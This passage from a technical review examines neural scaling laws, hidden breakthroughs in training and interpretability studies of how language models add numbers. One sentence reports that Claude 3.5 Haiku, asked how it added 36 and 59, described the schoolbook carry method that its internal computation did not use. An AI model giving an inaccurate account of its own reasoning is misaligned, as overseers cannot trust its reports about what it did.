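The remaining loss falls as $1/n$, which is a power law, even though the network learns each unit in a single step. The steps shrink as the list gets longer, so a chart of the average loss soon looks smooth.

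More generally, if use falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and learning a unit lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the predictions that need it, then

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over the whole list. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many units, so the remaining loss also falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

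For language models, the exponent is much smaller than in the table. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on Pythia models, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. With an exponent of 0.083, a network would need about 4,200 times as many units to halve its remaining loss. After the first thousand units, the next one would remove less than 0.01% of the remaining loss, too little to see on a chart.

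The theory also implies that an ability should seem to emerge when the units it needs lie close together on the list, because a growing model then learns them at about the same time and the task score jumps. If the units are spread out, the score rises gradually. One could forecast an ability by estimating how often predicting the training text requires it. For example, if a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a unit, and one prediction in 100 million uses that unit, the network should learn it after about 100 billion tokens. However, nobody has a reliable way to count such uses for a skill like multi-step arithmetic.

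Some evidence from exam questions fits this account. If all models learn the same units in the same order, the number of units learned determines both a model's loss and its abilities. Models of different sizes with the same loss should then have the same abilities, as Du and colleagues found for MMLU. Different training text would change the order, which could explain why the two versions of OpenLLaMA began to improve at different losses. The experiments with repeated runs fit less well, because networks that differed only in their random seeds learned different solutions to the same task.

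### A task made of separate units

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task that satisfies its assumptions. They combined 500 versions of sparse parity, in which a network must discover which few bits determine whether the answer is odd or even. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label indicating which version to solve, and each version depended on its own set of three bits. The frequencies of the versions followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common version appeared far more often than the rarest.

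They trained networks with one hidden layer, varying the width from 10 to 500 neurons in one set of experiments and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples in another. Average loss followed a power law in both cases, but the loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the width varied, possibly because the random starting weights affected which versions a network learned.

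This experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can consist entirely of sudden changes. It can't establish that ordinary text works the same way, because partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions on parity tasks, so the steps come from the choice of task.

### Losses on individual tokens

To study ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. (The exponent of 0.083 comes from the six smaller models, because the largest did not fit the trend.)

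Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these easy tokens added almost nothing to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. The losses on ordinary text did not form two clusters like those in the parity task, where a network had either solved a version of the task or not.

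The loss dropped at one particular model size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics for these two patterns, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one unit and polygenic if it depends on several. For instance, predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists might draw on grammar, the speakers' habits and some physics. If models learn these at different sizes, the loss on that word falls in several stages.

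The idea of polygenic tokens makes the theory hard to refute, because a sum of enough small steps can match almost any falling curve. A token that improves gradually is as compatible with the theory as one that improves suddenly. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

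Even the sudden drops might be noise, because there was only one model of each size. Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with several seeds. Baherwani and colleagues studied copying using Pythia runs with ten seeds per size, and these runs could be used to repeat the comparison for models with up to 410 million parameters.

### Looking for the units

The theory would be easier to test if researchers could identify the units without relying on the loss curves. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar.

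"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly, assigning each a probability above about 90%, and grouped them by how similar their gradients were. Many of the 400 groups had an understandable theme. In one group, each token was the next number in a sequence, so the correct token differed from example to example. Most groups contained a single repeated token, though usually in contexts that shared a reason to expect it.

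If the groups correspond to units, their sizes should follow the power law that the scaling exponent implies. The expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two are compatible, but this gives the theory little support because the measurement can't distinguish between scaling exponents with very different consequences. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an exponent of 0.24, with which a network would need only 18 times as many units to halve its remaining loss. With the measured exponent, which implies the expected slope of −1.08, it would need 4,200 times as many.

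The method also assumes that each token depends on a single unit, which Michaud and colleagues consider unlikely. It covers only tokens that the model already predicts well, but tokens with high losses determine most of the scaling curve.

### Predicted exponents and later tests

The theory makes a more demanding prediction about how the effect of data relates to the effect of model size. Suppose that a network needs a fixed number of examples, $\tau$, to learn a unit. With $D$ training examples, it learns units down to the one for which $D \times p_n = \tau$, where $p_n$ is the share of examples that use unit $n$. Because $p_n$ falls as $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the number of units grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining loss falls with the exponent

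$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1} = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N+1}.$$

The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Given that parameter exponent, the formula predicts 0.071 for data.

The theory predicts the same exponent for training steps when a network sees each example once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this prediction is usually too low, although the one for parameters can be accurate. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills in sequence. That model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published results. The Domino model still assumes separate skills, so the mismatch is evidence against the theory's assumed timing of the small drops in loss more than against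 their existence. Both models fail if the frequency of skill use falls exactly as $1/k$, because they then predict that the loss does not follow a power law in the number of parameters.

One way to repair the original theory is to let rare units take up more parameters than common ones. This lowers the exponent for parameters and can reverse the predicted order, but it adds another quantity that researchers can adjust to fit the data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets the number of parameters per unit vary from one task to another, and uses the theory to argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation should scale better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why a larger model needs more unique text to reach its potential, since repeating the same text adds no rare skills. Both derivations assume that separate units exist, so they can't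 establish that they do.

The units are also unlikely to be independent. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the theory mostly ignores how skills build on one another, and the units found after training often don't correspond to interpretable skills. A model probably needs to learn addition before it can learn to multiply long numbers, however often each appears in the text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a network of dependencies might be more realistic than a list.

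A sudden drop in the loss on one task may result from gradual changes inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually develop internal features for a task and then master it suddenly. These models saw each example only once, so memorisation did not cause the delay, unlike in modular addition. Describing a unit as either learned or not learned may therefore fit the model's performance better than the circuit that produces it.

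### Combinations of skills

A smooth loss curve can also hide how many combinations of skills a model has gained. According to Michaud and colleagues, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) presents a framework in which predicting text requires combining several skills from an underlying set.

Arora and Goyal argue that ability on combinations of skills can improve at essentially the same rate as ability on single skills, because text already consists of combinations. This contradicts the expectation that combinations will lag behind because the chances of having each skill multiply. Suppose that every passage needs five randomly chosen skills, and that a model fails on 10% of passages. Averaged over all pairs of skills, its failure rate on passages that need a given pair is also 10%. This rate falls as the loss falls, so the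 model doesn't need a separate stage of learning to combine skills.

A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 8 trillion groups of five. No training set could include examples of all those groups, so a model that handles most of them must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training.

The argument assumes that text mixes skills more or less at random, but in real text legal terms often occur with long sentences and rarely with chemistry. A model could therefore have a low average loss while failing on rare mixtures. The image models that Okawa and colleagues trained learned the combinations furthest from their training data last. The theory also starts from the smooth scaling law and doesn't identify a circuit that combines skills, so it is compatible with either explanation of emergence.

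### Splitting the loss by direction

If most tokens depend on several units, looking at tokens one at a time won't separate the units. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate them by also splitting up the changes in the network's weights. They studied checkpoints from single training runs, so their results concern jumps during training, not across model sizes.

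All the weights of a network together can be thought of as one point in a space with millions of dimensions. Training moves this point, and any movement is a sum of movements in separate directions, just as a walk to the north-east is a walk north plus a walk east. For a token $x$, the change in loss between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$ is approximately

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

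$\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient, and $b$ is one direction. The first bracket is the slope of this token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved in it. Suppose the slopes in two directions are −2 and 0.5, and the weights move by 0.1 and 0.2. The first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by +0.1, but the ordinary loss curve shows only the total, −0.1.

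For their method, POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and added a correction for this curvature to the formula. For each direction, they kept a running total of its contribution to the loss on every token. They then grouped tokens whose totals rose and fell at similar times, reasoning that these tokens probably depend on the same skill. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method allows for polygenic tokens.

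### Finding the carry in three-digit addition

They first applied this to a task with known skills. A three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, and they tracked its loss on 5,000 answer digits.

When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the place values, with thousands digits together, for example. The groups did not separate digits that received a carry from those that did not. In the best group, 51% had received one, which is close to the share expected without any separation, since random sums carry into the tens place 45% of the time and into the hundreds place just under 50%.

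With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group were carries, and the group included 74% of all carries, not counting digits that the grouping program had set aside as outliers. An older method that tracks individual weights instead of chosen directions reached 79% carries. The comparison with the ordinary loss somewhat favours POLCA, which had 50 directions in which to find a good group, while the ordinary loss had only one set of curves. But each group had at least 150 digits, so chance is very unlikely to have produced one with 97% carries.

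So the ordinary loss curves didn't reveal a distinction in how the network learned. But this doesn't show that the small network learned carrying as a general algorithm. The result would be much the same if it had learned separate rules for different pairs of digits and those rules had developed together. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not identify a circuit or undo the movement in one direction to see whether carrying failed.

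### Grammar in English text

For English, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four in which the average loss had increased. Of the 26 directions left, 22 contained at least one group of tokens that they could describe with a simple grammatical label, such as tokens that follow punctuation.

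One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", from similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Movement in this direction reduced the loss for one group while raising it for the other, although the reductions were generally larger. Several groups changed suddenly in one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Groups based on the ordinary curves showed sudden changes only very early in training, and the main skill they revealed was finishing a noun split into several tokens.

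This evidence is weaker than the addition result because nobody knows the correct list of skills for English. A program assigned the labels using parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group. They do not report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label. The method also favours grammatical themes, so it would probably miss a group based on meaning or factual knowledge.

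### How far the hidden steps depend on the method

The choice of directions affects the results. Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the addition analysis with random directions and with directions found from the checkpoints in shuffled order.

| Directions | Carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by curvature | 97% | 36% |
| Chosen by curvature, checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30% |
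| Random | 90% | 3% |

The carry group still appears when the directions are random, which suggests that it reflects something about the network. The number of hidden breakthroughs changes when the directions are random, so it can't be read as a count of sudden events in training.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also generous. Kangaslahti and colleagues find the point at which each token's curve accelerates most, average these points over a group, and count a breakthrough as hidden if the average comes after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. Any curve that isn't straight, even a gentle one, has a point of greatest acceleration. The 36% figure therefore reflects when the groups' curves accelerated most, but it doesn't show that they changed abruptly. A different cutoff would give a different count.

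A sudden change along one direction may also leave the network's predictions unchanged, because two directions can make equal and opposite jumps that cancel. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the grouping program on the addition task, where they knew which digits had carries, before using similar settings for English. They acknowledge that the best choice of directions is an open question, and that the method has been tried only on small models with closely spaced checkpoints.

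Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a more dramatic claim about changes hidden by the loss, with even less evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and report a distinct transition in the number and length of correctly spelled words, with nothing comparable in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the transition could come from the scoring, as it can with exact match.

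### Curves with a bend and no mechanism

A smooth formula can also describe a sudden improvement without any assumption about separate units. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed joining several power laws end to end with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula for an error $y$ at size $x$ is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

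The bend comes at size $d$, and $f$ determines how sharp it is. The error above its floor $a$ falls with exponent $c_0$ well below $d$ and with exponent $c_0 + c_1$ well above it. For example, if $c_0$ is 0.1 and $c_1$ is 0.9, a tenfold increase in size removes 21% of that error well before the bend and 90% well after it.

Caballero and colleagues used curves of this kind to model results that an ordinary power law cannot fit, including sharp improvements in arithmetic. Such a fit usefully describes the curve but doesn't identify the cause of a bend, since a new circuit, many newly memorised sums or a change of answer format could all produce the same one. Each additional bend also adds three adjustable numbers, so a close fit is less impressive when the curve has more bends.

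The formula also shows why a sharp bend is hard to forecast. When $x$ is well below $d$ and $f$ is small, the expression in the large brackets is almost exactly 1, whatever the values of $d$ and $c_1$, so results from small models contain almost no information about where the bend will come or how steep the curve will be after it.

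## Arithmetic inside language models: one algorithm or many heuristics

Researchers can't tell from scores whether a model has learned a procedure for adding or a growing set of narrow rules, so they have examined the internals of models that can already do arithmetic. Most of this work concerns problems that a model answers in a single pass, giving the answer as its next token without writing out any working.

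### Finding the neurons that produce the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models: GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion. None had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts looked like "226 − 68 =" and covered the four basic operations, with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token.

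The researchers ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations at a time with its activations from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely, the component helped to determine the answer.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, very few attention heads had much effect on arithmetic. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position.

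A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and raises or lowers the scores of certain output tokens in proportion to that number. For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

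### How partial rules single out an answer

Nikankin and colleagues then recorded how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed simple rules:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5
- a number or the result has a certain digit in a certain place
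- the two numbers are equal
- the result is one of a few unrelated values (found only for division).

The sum 132 + 122 shows how such rules can combine. The rules in the table are modelled on ones that the researchers found.

| Rule | Answers that fit this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| The result is between 240 and 270 | 31 numbers |
| Both numbers leave remainder 2 after division by 5, so the result leaves 4 | 244, 249, 254, 259, 264, 269 |
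| The tens digit of the result is 5 | 254, 259 |
| Both numbers are even, so the result is even | 254 |

A network's neurons add to the scores of particular answers rather than crossing out answers one at a time like this. The network then outputs the answer with the highest total. None of the rules in the table involves carrying a digit. If each rule is worth one point, 254 gets four points and no other number gets more than three. Without the last rule, 254 would tie with 259.

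A rule about only one of the two numbers can't favour an answer by itself. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons that respond to only one number often pass information to later layers, while neurons that respond to both raise the scores of answers directly.

### Removing the rules

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The figure is this high partly because their list of rules is long, with 83 possible remainder rules for each number and for the result. They also counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped with a rule by 60%. Because both choices make matches easier to find, removing the neurons is a better test.

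Removing all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on prompts it didn't apply to. One would expect a partial loss if several rules support each answer. In a second experiment, removing only neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

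They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons had rules that applied to the prompts it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But together those neurons raised the correct answer's score somewhat less than on the prompts it got right. Some didn't respond to prompts that fit their rule, and others did little to raise the score.

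### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use something closer to a single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, the same Pythia model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number $a$ by nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

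Each period $T$ works like a dial with $T$ positions. For example, the dial with 10 positions gives the last digit, and the dial with 100 gives the last two. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a helix because, as a number increases, its representation goes round the dials while moving along the line.

To add 36 and 59, the model would turn each dial by both numbers, as the small transformers did in modular addition. On the 100-position dial, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position for 95. On the 10-position dial, the two angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position for 5. A perfectly accurate 100-position dial would be enough to give the last two digits, but its neighbouring positions are only 3.6° apart, so the dials with fewer positions help to separate 95 from 94 and 96.

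Kantamneni and Tegmark also used patching to test whether GPT-J relies on this representation. They gave the model a sum with a different first number, then overwrote the internal state for that number with the state for $a$. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the answer $a + b$ by 8.34. When they instead inserted a reconstruction built from the nine helix quantities, the score rose by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard nine-number summary of the internal state raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect.

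They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the inputs and outputs, but much less for the procedure between them. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this calculation. They also allow that this may be one method among several, especially in Llama 3.1, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect.

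### A last digit and a rough size

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using units easier to interpret than neurons, then traced how these units influenced one another.

The model used parallel paths. One path combined the final digits, with a unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that favoured answers ending in 5. Other paths estimated the size of the sum, at one point placing it near 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough, and the model doesn't have to carry a 1 explicitly.

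The researchers tested this by suppressing units in the model. When they suppressed those for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 would fit 9 + 9. But when they suppressed those for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final 2. The paths are therefore fairly separate, but the effect of an intervention isn't always predictable. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so a model's explanation is poor evidence about what it computes.

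The unit for 6 + 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The unit is therefore more general than a memorised sum. A pupil who adds by carrying also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has part of the usual algorithm, but it estimates the size of the answer where the pupil would carry.

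### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons in different ways. A wave with period 5 that peaks when the sum leaves remainder 4 has these heights:

| Remainder of the sum after division by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the wave | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

A neuron that responds only when its input is above 0.5 responds only to remainder 4. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its input as a wave, and they found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons resemble combinations of waves with the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of those neurons' performance.

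Finding narrow rules doesn't exclude a broader procedure either. The Anthropic researchers point out that a single unit of this kind can't recognise every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. The unit receives one contribution from each number and responds if the two contributions have a positive total. If the total is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four contributions. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which narrow rules can provide.

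This also limits what the removal experiments can show. If the narrow neurons are steps in a broader procedure, removing them would break that procedure too.

Researchers disagree over whether the parts form one procedure that works for every pair of numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Pythia 77.2%, but an accurate set of dials would not fail on a fifth of these sums. Both models did worse on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J switches abruptly at 100 to a different representation for three-digit numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some units respond to sums that start with particular digits, a pattern that waves do not describe well.

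Most plausibly, the helix describes how these models represent numbers, and the heuristics describe how their neurons use that representation. The resulting method is more systematic than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, but it covers only a limited range of numbers, and covers it unevenly, so it is not a general algorithm for addition.

Learning to add does not always produce the same representation. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), how a model splits numbers into tokens determines whether it forms wave-like representations when it learns addition from scratch. When answers fit in a single token, several strategies work, and the representation varies at random with the training method.

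### Arithmetic rules over training

Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia's saved checkpoints to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final checkpoint at step 143,000.

The final set of rules formed gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, some neurons already followed the rule they would have at the end of training, and their share grew steadily. These neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint. Rules that did not last to the end of training mattered less and gradually disappeared. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model had no separate method that worked without them.

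Over 120,000 steps of further training, some heuristics replaced others, but the model did not switch to a different mechanism. This is the most direct evidence on whether the arithmetic heuristics in a general-purpose language model consolidate into one algorithm, and it counts against consolidation.

However, the analysis starts at 23,000 steps because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so it leaves out the period in which the ability appeared. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily and not abruptly, but their evidence supports this only for the later part of training. Pythia also got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on their prompts, and a model that never masters a task may not reach the stage at which consolidation would happen.

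*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that learning to predict texts about arithmetic gave a model an internal structure that works like a procedure. As training continued, the correct digit became easier to read from the model's internal state and stood out more from the alternatives. A growing set of heuristics would have the same effect, so this finding does not favour either account.

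### Larger models

If scale led to consolidation, the most accurate models should rely least on heuristics. The table gives the models' accuracy on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added instructions to their prompts, which helps explain why the models they tested scored higher.

| Model | Numbers up to 300 (Nikankin and colleagues) | Numbers up to 99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
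|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 97% | 98.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 97% | not tested |

On the larger numbers, accuracy rises from less than a third in GPT-J and Pythia to 97% in Llama 3. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in all four models, so this large gain did not require a switch to a general algorithm. Removing the relevant heuristics did more damage in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in GPT-J or Pythia, and the researchers suggest that the 70-billion-parameter model has a more sophisticated set of rules. Since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is only slightly larger than Pythia, most of the gain in accuracy must come from differences in training or design, not size.

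*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied the same classification to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The neurons mostly kept the same kind of rule whether a problem used symbols, words or code, although the agreement was weaker for division. A model can therefore reuse its rules across ways of writing a problem. This is a kind of generality, but it does not show whether the rules work for all numbers.

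*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that small transformers trained on addition learned the digits of a sum from the leading digit to the units, the reverse of the order people use. The order stayed the same when the models grew from about 10 million to 100 million parameters, and when training started from a billion-parameter Pythia model that had already trained on ordinary text. This order suggests that the models begin by estimating the size of the answer. It doesn't show how they add once they have learned every digit, and 100 million parameters is still small.

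### Longer numbers

Longer numbers are a harder test because rules for ranges and final digits don't extend to them easily. If a model combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, the estimate must be within 5 of the true sum to identify the right number, however large the sum is. The allowed error is about 5% for a sum near 100, but about one part in 200,000 for a sum near a million.

Splitting numbers into smaller pieces avoids this problem but creates another. Llama 3 represents long numbers as tokens of up to three digits, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. To add 457,612 and 231,405, a model could add 457 and 231 to get 688, but the correct first token is 689 because 612 and 405 add up to more than 1,000. The model has to detect that carry before it writes any of the later digits, and rules for adding three-digit numbers don't include this step.

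*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with a billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from the model's internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent, with a score of 12.7%. A modified form of training raised that score to 84.8%, but exact-match accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in training, so a good internal representation of the sum was not enough to produce a method that worked at any length.

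According to the same paper, that failure could occur because a model lacks a general procedure, or because it has one but can't represent longer numbers well enough to use it. A collapse in accuracy doesn't show which is the cause.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares how accuracy falls with length in larger commercial models. A simple formula fitted the errors of Google's Gemini Flash and of DeepSeek but not those of Gemini Pro, possibly because Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt required all three models to work digit by digit, the formula fitted Gemini Pro's errors too. This is only indirect evidence about single-pass addition, because large models can write out intermediate steps, and the second test required them to.

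Transformers can do accurate arithmetic. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes small transformers that add and subtract multi-digit numbers with 99.9999% accuracy, using addition circuits for both operations. But these models were built by reusing circuits from a model already trained to add, so their accuracy doesn't show that training on ordinary text would produce the same procedure.

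### A sharp rise from many small rules

Adding narrow rules one at a time can still make performance rise sharply, because a model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose that a model chooses among 1,000 possible answers, and that each rule it learns raises the score of the correct answer by 1 compared with all the others. With $k$ rules, the probability of the correct answer is

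$$p = \frac{e^k}{e^k + 999}.$$

| Rules learned, $k$ | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

The first four rules seem to have almost no effect, and the next six raise the probability from 5% to 96%. The rules are equally important, and none is a general algorithm. Real rules favour several answers at once, so the numbers would differ in practice.

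GPT-3's jump in addition could have happened this way, though these studies don't show that it did. If it did, the mechanism explanation would be right that the network had acquired new internal mechanisms, but the jump would not have come from a single new computation.

### What consolidation would look like

If a model had consolidated its addition heuristics into one algorithm, removing the neurons for results between 240 and 270 would no longer have much effect, even on sums in that range. Removing the part that handles carrying would make the model worse at every sum with a carry, whatever the digits and wherever the carry occurred, but would have little effect on other sums.

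Checkpoints saved during the change should show the contribution of the range and digit rules shrinking while accuracy holds steady or improves, just as the contribution of memorised answers shrank in modular addition. Researchers would need checkpoints from before and after the ability appeared, in a model that eventually adds almost perfectly. Pythia does not reach that accuracy.

The procedure should also work on numbers longer than those in the arithmetic training data. For a fair test, researchers would first have to check that the model represents the longer numbers accurately. If the model then added them correctly using the same components as for short numbers, a collection of range rules would be a very unlikely explanation.

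## What each explanation implies for consolidation

Arithmetic accuracy rose from about 30% in one current language model to 97% in another, with no sign that an algorithm had replaced the heuristics. A large gain in score and consolidation are therefore separate events, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the other. The table lists what researchers found in each of the seven cases.

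| Case | Did the score jump? | Does the jump remain under continuous metrics? | Did an identified mechanism form? | Is it general? | Did it replace heuristics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's arithmetic | Yes, between model sizes | No, partial credit gives a gradual rise | Not examined | Unknown | Unknown |
| Multiple-choice exams | It bends, then climbs gradually | Yes, on MMLU | None identified | Unknown | Unknown |
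| Copying from context | Yes, during training | Yes | Yes, induction heads | Yes, for repeated sequences | Only in one toy model |
| Modular addition | Yes, on unseen pairs | Yes | Yes, well before the jump | Yes, for the whole table | Yes, it replaced memorised answers |
| Repeated training runs | Yes in single runs, less so on average | Yes, runs still form two clusters | Inferred from answers | In some runs | In some runs, not always permanently |
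| The smooth loss curve | Not on average, but on some parts of a task | The loss is already continuous | No circuit identified | Unknown | Not tested |
| Arithmetic inside language models | Researchers did not study the onset | Not tested | Yes, many narrow rules | No | No |

Only modular addition has a yes in every column. Its jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, so there the jump did mark the replacement. But that network was trained very differently from a language model.

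The gaps in the table include the two jumps that started the debate about emergence, GPT-3's arithmetic and the exams. Nobody has identified a mechanism behind either. The best answers about mechanisms come from tasks that researchers chose because they could work out the solution.

### If the scoring rule explains the jump

When a harsh scoring rule explains a jump, the jump is not evidence for consolidation, because the rule would make any steady improvement look like a jump. Consolidation could still be happening, with a general algorithm gradually replacing heuristics while the scoring rule hides most of the process.

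Suppose a network's heuristics get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 60% of the time, and a general algorithm gets each digit right 99% of the time. The algorithm gradually produces a larger share of the digits. If errors are independent, the scores are as follows.

| Share of digits the algorithm handles | Accuracy per digit | Exact match on ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1% |
| 25% | 70% | 3% |
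| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 75% | 89% | 32% |
| 100% | 99% | 90% |

Exact match stays low until the algorithm handles most of the digits and then rises steeply, even though consolidation proceeds at a constant pace. A second network that never forms an algorithm, but whose heuristics improve from 60% to 99% accuracy per digit, would have the same values in the last two columns. Scoring with partial credit would remove the jump in both networks but would not distinguish them.

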